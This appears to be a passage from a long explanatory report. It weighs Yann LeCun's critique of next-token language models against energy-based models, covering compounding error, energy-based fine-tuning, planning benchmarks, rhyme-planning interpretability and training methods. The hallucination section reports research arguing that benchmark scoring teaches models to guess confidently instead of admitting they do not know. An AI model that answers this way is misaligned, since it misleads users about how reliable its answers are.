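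Engineers met the same problem earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Recordings of a good driver don't show how to steer back from the edge of the road, because a good driver never drifts there. A small error takes a car trained on these recordings somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes larger errors. A commenter on the LessWrong post concluded that language models would need an impossibly large set of their own mistakes with corrections.

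Older theory supported this worry, with bounds on the copy's shortfall against the expert that grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this growth came from theorists measuring training error by counting wrong actions one step at a time. Language models train on the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. These losses add up to a score for the whole text, so minimising them fits the distribution over whole texts.

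The result assumes that the model class, the set of models that training could produce, contains the true source of the text. Given n training texts and a class of |Π| models, with probability 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the model's texts and the real ones is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, whatever the length of the texts. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training texts and δ = 1%, the unsquared distance is at most about 0.06. On any quality score from 0 to 1, the model's average is then at most about 0.06 below the source's. A real language model has vastly more than a million possible settings, so the 0.06 figure does not carry over to it, but the lack of dependence on length does.

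Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate expert programs on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The gap in performance between the imitators and the experts stayed flat or shrank slightly as the task got longer. In small experiments with transformers generating text, the gap was largely independent of length, though they describe those results as more nuanced.

But no model class contains the true source of all human text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case by comparing the model that training finds with the best model in the class. In bad cases, the trained model's squared distance from the source grows in proportion to the text length H, while the best model stays close to the source. If the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, next-token training may return a model with a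 squared distance of around 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens.

Every model in that comparison, including the best one, writes one token at a time. The problem is that next-token training picks a poor model from the class. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that sums per-token losses has this weakness, with an error factor that grows at least in proportion to length. Another estimator avoids it in principle, but requires a nested optimisation that is impractical at scale. They also show that, for a simplified family of models, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better, given a standard assumption from cryptography. This is a serious result against next-token training, and LeCun's critics rarely address it. It is still milder than the claim on his slide, because the factor grows in proportion to length rather than exponentially.

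One argument in the LessWrong discussion does produce an exponential. If a model's next-token probabilities differ slightly from those of human text, the differences multiply, so the model's text becomes exponentially less likely to have come from a person as it gets longer. The mathematics is roughly right, but text can differ from human writing without being worse. Two novelists' habits also differ a little in every sentence, and after a hundred pages neither could plausibly have written the other's book, but this doesn't make either book worse.

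### Energy-Based Fine-Tuning

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for exposure bias whose name includes "energy". It starts from an earlier measurement of how uncertain a model is about each successive token of its own text. A perfect model's uncertainty would stay flat, but in real models it rises as the text gets longer, even when they predict human text well.

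Their method, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), trains an ordinary language model further, on its own output:

1. The model reads the start of a human text and writes several continuations, each only eight tokens long.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads each continuation, and the human one. Its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth become a list of numbers, the features.
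3. Each continuation earns a reward for having features similar to the human continuation's, and loses some for being similar to the model's other attempts.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded continuations more likely.

The reward for continuation ŷ_j is 2φ(ŷ_j)·φ(y) minus twice the average of φ(ŷ_j)·φ(ŷ_i) over the other continuations ŷ_i, where φ gives a text's features and y is the human text. The subtraction stops the model from writing the same thing every time. If the human text has features (1, 0) and two continuations have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), their rewards are 2 and 0. If both continuations have features (1, 0), each gets a reward of 2 − 2 = 0, and they no longer change the model in training.

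Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with ordinary next-token fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing its tests. They used 100,000 programming questions and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Lower is better in the last two rows.

| | Before training | Next-token | Tests as reward | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, single best guess | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
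| At least one of 16 tries correct | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Loss on unseen human solutions | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Mismatch with human features | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |

EBFT performed as well as training on test results, without running any tests. It also predicted human solutions better than next-token training, which trains directly on that prediction. On raw code from GitHub, which comes without tests, its best-guess accuracy was 54.8%, against 50.4% for next-token training. The advantage on translation was small, and reinforcement learning that began from a fine-tuned model solved slightly more coding problems than EBFT with one randomly sampled try (52.9% against 51.0%) and with four (66.2% against 65.9%). The gains on code carried over to models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but nobody knows yet whether they would hold at the scale of commercial models.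 Each update also takes longer than in ordinary fine-tuning.

The feature mismatch grows with the length of the text, and the team's blog post, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, calls the growth a genuine calibration failure. According to the paper, though, only part of the increase is the model's fault, because longer texts vary more and the measure would rise even for a perfect model. EBFT's lead over the other methods widened on texts far longer than the eight tokens it trained on, which is better evidence that it reduces drift.

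The name comes from the mathematics of a closely related problem. With an added penalty for differing from the original model, the best solution multiplies the original probabilities by exp(−E), where the energy E is a weighted sum of the features. The experiments left this penalty out, and EBFT never learns E. The finished model also writes one token at a time, with no search. So the evidence here favours judging whole passages during training, but the experiments did not test minimising energy to produce an answer.

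### Hallucination

On Fridman's podcast, LeCun explained hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, by the same drift. Each token carries some risk of leaving the set of reasonable answers, and the risk adds up. Drift can't be the main cause, because a model asked for the birthday of an obscure scientist may give a wrong date in its first few tokens, before errors have had time to accumulate.

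Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at OpenAI, give a better explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that writes only true statements could also sort true statements from false ones, so writing must be at least as hard as sorting. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help a model sort them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

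Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often teaches models to guess rather than say they don't know, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that scoring, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know." They suggest stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would lose three points, so a model would gain on average by guessing only when it was more than 75% sure.

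Neither cause has much to do with writing from left to right. An energy function trained on the same text would have no basis for giving the true birthday a lower energy than the day after it. It could represent this uncertainty by giving every date a similar energy, just as a language model can by spreading its probabilities across dates. Majumdar also cites a proof that hallucination is inevitable for any class of models that a computer program could list, which would include energy-based ones.

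### How long a task can models finish?

LeCun's formula implies a limit on the length of task a model can complete, so the most direct evidence is how that limit has changed. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated that this length doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, for the best models from 2019 onwards. At that rate, it grows about a thousandfold in six years. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, though its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

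The figures for the longest tasks are uncertain. METR's set includes 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the rest are estimates. The trend also changes somewhat depending on which tasks are included.

These results are consistent with the formula's shape. If success falls exponentially with length, the length at which a model succeeds half the time is inversely proportional to e, so it would double every seven months, as observed, if e halved every seven months. But the results undercut LeCun's conclusion that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign, because the limit has grown a thousandfold while the models have gone on writing one token at a time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Landymore reported, written with Claude and confirmed by two Lean organisations, is even harder to reconcile with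 the slide, since one uncorrected error would have invalidated it.

### Would minimising energy avoid the problem?

A program that minimises energy over a whole answer can change any part of it at any time, so the assumption that errors can't be corrected doesn't apply to it. This is an advantage over a model that can only add to what it has written, but the chance of a fully correct answer can still fall as the answer gets longer. Suppose an energy is a sum of n terms, one for each step of an answer, and each term has an independent 1% chance of giving a wrong step lower energy than the right one. Then even a perfect search returns a fully correct answer with probability 0.99^n. The same formula applies to any system that has to get n separate decisions right, whatever order it makes them in.

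An energy function can do better if its terms link the steps, so that a contradiction between two distant lines raises the total energy. But a transformer also has the earlier line as input when it generates the later one, so it has the information needed to detect the same contradiction.

The search can also fail by stopping in a local minimum, as Hopfield's network did in about a tenth of his trials, and linking the steps usually makes the landscape rougher. Errors in the learned score matter too. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, notes that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier can become catastrophic when the verifier steers a model's writing. The paper proposes a sampling method that sometimes backtracks, deleting recent tokens and trying again, and proves that this method is more robust to the verifier's errors. Backtracking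 gives an autoregressive model some of the ability to revise that critics say it lacks.

LeCun's own design also has a stage that writes token by token. On the podcast he described a system that searches for the abstract representation of an answer with the lowest energy, then passes it to an autoregressive decoder that turns it into text. He expects the decoder to be simple, since the thinking is already done. If so, its e should be very small, and an answer's reliability would depend mostly on whether the search found the right representation.

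## Can a next-token predictor plan ahead?

A model that writes from left to right produces text only by scoring possible next tokens, so any planning it does must show up in those scores. In theory, the scores can fully account for everything that might follow. Trained models fall short of that, but the larger ones measurably look ahead. Reasoning models now solve planning problems on which earlier language models scored zero.

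### From whole-text energies to next-token scores

Blondel and colleagues prove that, for any energy-based model that scores complete texts up to some maximum length, exactly one next-token distribution gives each text the same probability as the energy-based model does. They also prove that the conversion works in reverse. The derivation uses only the chain rule of probability.

Write s for the text so far and y for a possible next token. The reward r(s, y) is the energy that y adds, with its sign reversed. The energy-based model gives each complete text a weight, which is e raised to the sum of its rewards, and a probability in proportion to that weight. To find how likely y is to come next, add up the weights of all the complete texts that begin with s and then y, and divide by the total weight of all the texts that begin with s. The rewards already collected in s appear in every term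 and cancel. What remains for y is exp(r(s, y)) times the summed weight of everything that could come after it. If F, for "future", stands for the logarithm of that sum, the next-token model needs the score

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + F(s, y), where F(s, y) = log Σ exp(q(s′, y′)),

s′ is the text s with y added, and the sum runs over every token y′ that could follow. The end token has no future, so its score is just its reward. A program can start there and work backwards to the first token.

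Reinforcement learning researchers call this the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation sets a situation's value to that of its best continuation. The soft version instead takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the best value when one continuation is much better than the rest and higher when several are about equally good. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) had already connected the equation to energy-based models, with q as the negative energy and F as the logarithm of a partition function.

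In the two-token example from the first section, the first token's own cost favours A, which would win 73% of the time. Adding the future reverses this:

| First token | Reward r | Future F | Score q | exp(q) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | log(e⁻³ + e⁻³) = −2.31 | −2.31 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| B | −1 | log(e⁰ + e⁻³) = 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.386 | 0.80 |

The exponentials sum to 0.486, which is the partition function of the whole-text energy. The next-token model assigns A a probability of 0.95 after B, so BA has the same 76% probability as before.

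The two models define the same probability distribution, but that doesn't mean either one finds the text with the lowest energy. F sums over all possible continuations, so a token with many mediocre continuations can outscore a token with one excellent continuation. Suppose 100 texts that start with C each have an energy of 0, and one text that starts with D has an energy of −4. The D text is the likeliest single text, at 35%, but a program that always takes the likeliest next token picks C first. LeCun wants machines to minimise energy, and the theorem doesn't remove the need to search for the minimum.

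### Learning to look ahead

Turning an energy into next-token scores takes far more computation than the reverse. With a vocabulary of V tokens and texts of length T, it takes about V^T calculations, while turning next-token scores into an energy takes about V × T, which a computer can do in parallel.

Training avoids that sum because the data already reflects the answer. If a corpus came from the toy distribution, about 80% of its texts would start with B, and a next-token model could learn that figure by counting, without computing F. Blondel and colleagues show that, in general, next-token training and maximum-likelihood training of an energy-based model have the same best solution. Dai and Du similarly describe autoregressive models as samplers for an energy-based model, with learned predictions replacing the intractable sums.

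This equivalence assumes that the models can represent any function, as a gigantic lookup table could. Real networks have to generalise to texts that were not in their training data. An energy network can process the whole text before scoring it, while a next-token network has to score each token and estimate the value of all its possible continuations from only the preceding text. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the next-token network has both tasks, but leave open how much harder this makes learning.

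A simple path-finding task tests whether a next-token predictor can plan ahead. Several separate paths lead out from a central point, and the model receives a shuffled list of links and a target at the end of one path. It must write the route from the centre to the target. Every step after the first only requires looking up the next link, but the first requires tracing the path back from the target. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, call that first choice the hardest token to predict. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, who introduced the task, argued in 2024 that next-token training is inherently short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that the ideal solution to next-token training does look ahead, so failures must come from not reaching that solution. Both claims can be true, since a trained model may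 fall short of the ideal solution and pick the wrong path.

Blondel and colleagues bound how far a next-token model's distribution can be from the ideal one when its scores are inexact. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence is at most 2 × T × ε, where T is the text's length in tokens and ε is the largest error in any score. This bound grows in proportion to length, not exponentially, but guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 on texts of 1,000 tokens would require every score in every possible context to be within 0.00005 of its ideal value. They also show that some transformer can reach any chosen accuracy, though its internal vectors must get wider as the vocabulary grows.

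Their experiments confirm the theorem at a scale small enough to compute the partition function exactly. They used vocabularies of four or eight tokens, at most 65,536 possible texts, and transformers with between about 3,600 and 77,000 parameters. The energy-based and next-token models reached the same loss and followed nearly the same path to it, though the next-token models were slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. Because the target probabilities came from simple formulas applied to arbitrary strings, the experiments provide little evidence about whether a network can learn lookahead that depends on meaning.

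### Reinforcement learning as distillation

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to increase a reward R(x, y) for complete replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model p_ref. If they could choose any distribution over replies, the best one would be

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

This is an energy-based model with the energy −R(x, y) − log p_ref(y|x). Suppose a pretrained model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 3 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives weights of 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.0 for correct answers and 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 for wrong ones, so the ideal model is correct 69% of the time.

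For realistic replies, nobody can sample from this distribution efficiently, so developers train a next-token model to come as close to it as possible. Blondel and colleagues show that the usual reinforcement learning objective does this, because maximising it also minimises the KL divergence between the next-token model and the ideal energy-based one. Training one model to reproduce another's behaviour is called distillation. In a footnote, *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) described distilling an energy-based model this way as "compiling system 2 into system 1", after the psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking. LeCun's own design includes a similar step, in which a fast network learns to imitate the plans that slow search found.

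A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning has already learned from scores given to whole answers. It uses what it learned one token at a time, and how well it plans depends on how much of the ideal distribution it learned in training.

### Planned rhymes

Rhyming verse can test whether trained models look ahead in this way, because the end of a line constrains the words before it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and traced how it produced the reply "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Jacopin (2026) summarises their findings in *Planning or Improvisation?*. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature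 for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with it 70% of the time.

The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, which is the strongest sign of planning. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some plans or the model sometimes wrote lines without planning the rhyme.

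Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, separate two abilities that a planner needs. Forward planning means that an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. Backward planning means that the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit the future word. In their simplest test, a real-language version of the two-token example, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because "accountant" comes next. A model that chose the article without regard to the next word would write "a", which is more common in English.

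Among the Qwen-3 models Hanna and Ameisen tested, the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and switching off its features for words like "accountant" made it get fewer of them right. The middle-sized models had similar features but used them less reliably. Amplifying those features made the models choose "an" more often, so they already had the beginnings of the mechanism.

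Couplets were harder. The same 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and the team could steer it to a different rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words it wrote before the new rhyme did not make that rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had, so the model was planning the rhyme ahead but hardly choosing the earlier words to fit it.

Other models differ in ways that size alone doesn't explain. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's internal state at the line break with its state from a poem with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of endings to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it did almost nothing, although a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from their states at the line break. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. *What's the plan?*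 (2026) found a similar split between smaller models, with steering at the line break working in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. On the rabbit couplet, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence of planning in Gemma-2-2B and suggested that the model improvises.

Jacopin's experiments covered four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. He calls this a boundary condition on the Anthropic result, not a refutation, because his models and tools were much smaller.

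I read these results as good evidence of lookahead in some models and weak evidence against it in the others.

A transformer can attend to the rhyme word at any later token, so it may rhyme well even if it stores no plan at the line break. The theorem doesn't require a stored plan either, because F sums over many possible endings and doesn't have to single one out.

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning might develop late. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" receives a small penalty on that token, then continues from the correct "an" in the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, which should put more pressure on it to plan.

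### Planning benchmarks

Planning puzzles test lookahead over many more steps, and a program can check the answers. In the best-known puzzle, Blocksworld, a solver must rearrange stacks of blocks to match a target, moving one block at a time. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reviewed two years of results on PlanBench, a benchmark they had developed in 2022, soon after GPT-3. They described progress as surprisingly slow until OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did far better but was still far from a perfect score.

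PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps, and some current models score close to the maximum on the benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averages about 97% on four of PlanBench's task sets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but reached 100% on three of the four as part of a pipeline of agents built around a formal planning language.

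*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a harder test, with 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. A second version of the test replaced all meaningful names with random strings, so the models could not tell from the name of an action such as "drive" what it did. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

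| Solver | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won its track at the 2023 International Planning Competition, overall. But on Sokoban, where one wrong push can trap a box permanently, Gemini solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Memory might explain some of Gemini's success with random names, because its chain of thought shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. But on the four it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had before the names were randomised.

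Bohnet and colleagues also asked whether such plans are efficient. When they increased the number of blocks that had to end up in the target tower, Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some tasks with more than 100 such blocks, while conventional planners struggled at about 25. But the planner that guarantees shortest plans had only 60 seconds per task, and the paper reports optimal plans for only 21% of these tasks, which seems inconsistent with its claim of near-perfect precision. When the team put two of the required blocks in each starting tower, so that the order of moves mattered more, Gemini solved about as many tasks (58%) but found the shortest plan for only 10%. It seems to have learned an efficient routine for the simple case and to use a cruder one when subgoals interfere.

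Results are weaker for agents that use software tools. On *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which requires agents to navigate a very large set of tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% and most other models stayed below 60%. Every model in the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) did worse when planning a whole task in advance than when planning one step at a time with feedback. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs of 20 to 200 steps and found that most failures began with an error in reasoning or planning, which current models then failed to locate afterwards. LeCun's complaint that agents cannot foresee the results of their actions is too strong for Blocksworld but describes a real weakness in tool-using agents.

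### Chain of thought as extra computation

Nearly all the progress on these puzzles came from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A standard transformer does use the same computation on every token, as critics say, but this limits the computation for the whole answer only if the model has to answer at once. A network with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in sequence before it outputs a token. It can't finish a calculation in one pass if that calculation needs 1,000 steps that each depend on the last and can't be skipped. If the model writes down intermediate results, each new token brings another pass through all 60 layers, and each pass can use the results already written.

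Under standard assumptions, a transformer of fixed depth that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that very shallow circuits can compute. If it can first write a number of intermediate tokens that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, it can solve anything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe the second class is much larger, but nobody has proved it. Like the equivalence theorem, the result about intermediate tokens shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

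In practice, models do use more computation on harder problems. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The language models needed clusters of specialised chips, while the conventional planners typically solved a task within seconds on a single processor core.

Developers can also add computation without adding text. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, train a transformer to pause at selected positions and feed its internal states back into itself for several steps before choosing a token. During training, each step predicts one of the tokens ahead. The method substantially outperformed ordinary next-token models on mazes, Sudoku and a logic task. The model still writes from left to right, so extra computation on a difficult token does not require an energy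 function. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* instead let a model use sampled continuations when choosing a token. The model beat larger ordinary transformers on several tasks, though the researchers suspected that for some of them the extra computation helped more than the continuations did.

LeCun replies that this works only for language. He debated the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown around the time LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta. According to The Decoder, Brown pointed out that language models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun answered with his objection about video, that nobody can list every possible future of a physical scene, and maintained that language models cannot truly plan.

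A second limit is that reinforcement learning needs a reward. For proofs, programs and Blocksworld plans, a computer can supply one easily and almost without error. For a business strategy or a difficult conversation it can't, so developers must train a reward model on human judgements. This limits what reasoning models can learn, but energy-based models have the same problem, because an energy function also has to be based on some measure of which answers are good.

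### Mathematical proofs in 2026

Research mathematics is the hardest test of planning in text so far, because a proof may need an early idea whose purpose becomes clear only much later. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found an arrangement with more such pairs than the square grids that mathematicians had thought were close to the best possible. According to *OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year Erdős conjecture* (2026), the model had no scaffolding, fine-tuning or prompting specific to the field.

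Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, which says that in any network that stays connected when any single link is removed, some collection of loops passes through every link exactly twice. The problem had been open for about 50 years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that 64 copies of the model, working in parallel, finished in under an hour. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model's abilities to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The Claude proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

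These systems are language models that write tokens in sequence, but some had considerable scaffolding around them. Running 64 copies in parallel is a form of search, because the copies can try different approaches and the system can keep what works. Lean organisations independently confirmed the Riemann proof. A supporter of energy-based models could fairly say that generating many candidates and keeping the ones that pass a test is close to what LeCun recommends. But next-token models write the text being searched, and the unit-distance result needed no scaffolding.

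LeCun compared theorem proving to chess before most of these results appeared, and the comparison weakens his claim that next-token predictors cannot plan. Chess programs play well because they look many moves ahead. If theorem proving is like chess, a language model that proves theorems is also planning, and his claim can hold only where the moves are not symbols and no program can check the result.

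## How are energy-based models trained, and what does it cost?

An energy function is useful only if it assigns lower energy to good answers than to bad ones. A training corpus supplies the good answers, which are sentences people wrote, but not the far larger number of strings nobody would write. Training methods for energy-based models differ mainly in how they raise the energy of answers missing from the data, and this step takes most of the computation.

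### Collapse

If a network is trained only to lower the energy of correct pairs (x, y), and energies can't go below zero, it can succeed perfectly by outputting zero for every pair. Wrong answers then have the same energy as right ones, so searching for the lowest energy can't tell them apart. Researchers call this failure collapse.

Collapse can also happen less obviously. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes by LeCun and Anna Dawid, describes a model in which one network turns x into a list of numbers, another does the same for y, and the energy is the distance between the lists. Two photographs of the same dog should produce lists that are close together. But if training only shrinks distances, both networks will probably output the same constant list for every input, which makes the energy zero even for a photograph of a dog and one of a teapot.

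Ordinary regression can't collapse, because its energy is the squared distance between y and the network's prediction, which rises as y moves away from that prediction. However, it has only one minimum for each x. If half the recorded drivers turned left at a fork and half turned right, the prediction that minimizes squared error is to drive straight ahead. According to the lecture notes, every model that can offer several answers to one input can also collapse. That ability is one of the main attractions of energy functions, so a safeguard against collapse is hard to avoid.

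### Raising the energy of wrong answers

Contrastive methods lower the energy of the right answer and raise the energy of chosen wrong ones. A simple version uses the loss max(0, E(right) − E(wrong) + m), where m is a margin. With a margin of 1, a right answer with energy 2 and a wrong one with energy 2.5 give a loss of 0.5, and the loss reaches zero once the wrong answer's energy is at least 1 higher. A model that gives every answer the same energy always has a loss of m, so this loss penalizes collapse.

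Maximum-likelihood training also works this way. By the Boltzmann formula, the loss for a correct answer y is

−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) + log Z(x)

To train the network, a program needs the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, written ∇. The gradient of log Z is ∇Z divided by Z. Since Z is the sum of exp(−E(x, y′)) over all answers y′, each answer contributes −exp(−E(x, y′)) × ∇E(x, y′) to ∇Z. Dividing by Z turns the exponentials into the model's own probabilities, so

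∇[−log p(y|x)] = ∇E(x, y) − Σ p(y′|x) ∇E(x, y′)

The second term is the average of ∇E over the model's own answers. Each training step therefore lowers the energy of the correct answer and raises the energy of every answer in proportion to the probability the model currently assigns it.

In the two-token example from the first section, the energies of AA, AB, BA and BB were 3, 3, 1 and 4, and BA had a probability of 0.76. Suppose the training text is BA and each energy is a separate adjustable number. The gradient for BA is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, and the gradients for AA, AB and BB are −0.10, −0.10 and −0.04. A step of size 1 lowers the energy of BA to 0.76 and raises the others to 3.10, 3.10 and 4.04. When the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, the two terms cancel on average and training stops.

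A program can compute the second term exactly for four texts but not for V^T texts, where it can instead estimate the average from samples of the model's own output. For continuous data, the usual sampler is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on the energy with a little random noise added at each step. The sampler can take very many steps to visit all the low-energy regions, and training needs new samples after every update.

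Contrastive divergence saves time by starting the sampler at a training example and running only a few steps, often just one. Dai and Du point out that this keeps the samples near the data. If the network has mistakenly assigned low energy to a region far away, the sampler never visits it and training never corrects it. A program that later starts its search from random noise may well end up there.

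Noise-contrastive estimation avoids sampling from the model. It mixes real examples with samples from a known noise distribution and trains the model to tell them apart. If the model gives a text a probability of 0.02 and the noise distribution gives it 0.01, then with equal numbers of real and noise texts, the text is real with probability 0.02/0.03, or two thirds. Computing the model's probability would normally require the normalising constant Z, but this method treats log Z as one more number to learn. In question answering, every question has its own Z, so another version trains the model to pick the right answer from a set that also contains noise answers, and Z cancels because all the answers share it. Both versions need noise that resembles real text, because a model that only has to distinguish real sentences from random tokens will not learn to recognise subtle mistakes.

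LeCun objects to all these methods for the same reason he objects to computing Z, which is that there are too many wrong answers. In summer-school slides, LeCun (2022) wrote that contrastive methods scale "very badly with dimension", and the lecture notes say the scaling can be exponential, just as the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

This objection is strong against methods that try to surround the data with sampled wrong answers, but weaker against likelihood training in general. The likelihood gradient weights each wrong answer by its probability, so the energy of nonsense that already has high energy doesn't need to be raised further. Next-token training is also contrastive by the lecture notes' definition, but it doesn't need to sample wrong tokens because the softmax covers all of them. The difficulty is specific to scoring whole answers, where training has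 to search for the wrong answers that the model rates too highly.

Dai and Du describe training a second network to produce low-energy answers while the energy function learns to reject them. The second network can be an autoregressive model. Of the methods they compare, only this one produces samples that can keep getting closer to the energy-based model's distribution. But if the second network falls behind the energy function, lowering the training loss no longer improves the likelihood.

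The lecture notes also argue that maximum likelihood rewards making the energy infinitely low in an infinitely narrow region around the data, so the weights need extra limits. This applies mainly to continuous data such as images, because the likelihood of a text is a probability and can't exceed 1.

### Score matching and diffusion

Another way to avoid the partition function is to learn only the slope of the energy. Z(x) is the same for every candidate answer y, so it disappears when log p(y|x) is differentiated with respect to y. This leaves −∇_y E, which statisticians call the score.

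Score matching trains the slope of the model's energy to match the slope of the data's negative log-density. The data's slope is unknown, but Aapo Hyvärinen proved that minimising a quantity that doesn't contain it gives the same optimum. In one dimension, this quantity is the average over the data of ½ × slope² − curvature, which is low when the energy is level at the data and curves upwards around it. For example, if the energy is ½ky² and the data is centred on zero with a variance of 4, the slope is ky and the curvature is k, so the average is 2k² − k. This is 0 for a flat energy (k = 0) and lowest at k = ¼, which gives the energy of a normal distribution with variance 4.

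Computing the curvature term takes one backward pass through the network per dimension, or 49,152 passes for a 128 × 128 colour image. Denoising score matching removes this term by adding random noise to a clean example and training the slope at the noisy point to lead back to the clean one. Repeating this at many noise levels gives diffusion models, which many image generators use. These models start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time.

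A diffusion model usually outputs the direction of movement without computing an energy. This makes training take much less computation, because a network that outputs an energy needs one differentiation to get the slope and another to train it. But without an energy, the model has no score for comparing two finished answers. Gladstone and colleagues point out that estimating a diffusion model's likelihood can take hundreds or thousands of steps and still give only an approximation, so developers who want to pick the best of several outputs usually add a separate verifier. The directions a diffusion model learns also need not be the slope of any single function.

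Equilibrium Matching is a compromise that avoids running the search during training. One version learns an explicit energy function by training its slope on mixtures of data and noise, with a target slope that shrinks to zero at the data. The same energy function covers all noise levels. However, the model is not a likelihood model, so differences in energy need not correspond to differences in probability.

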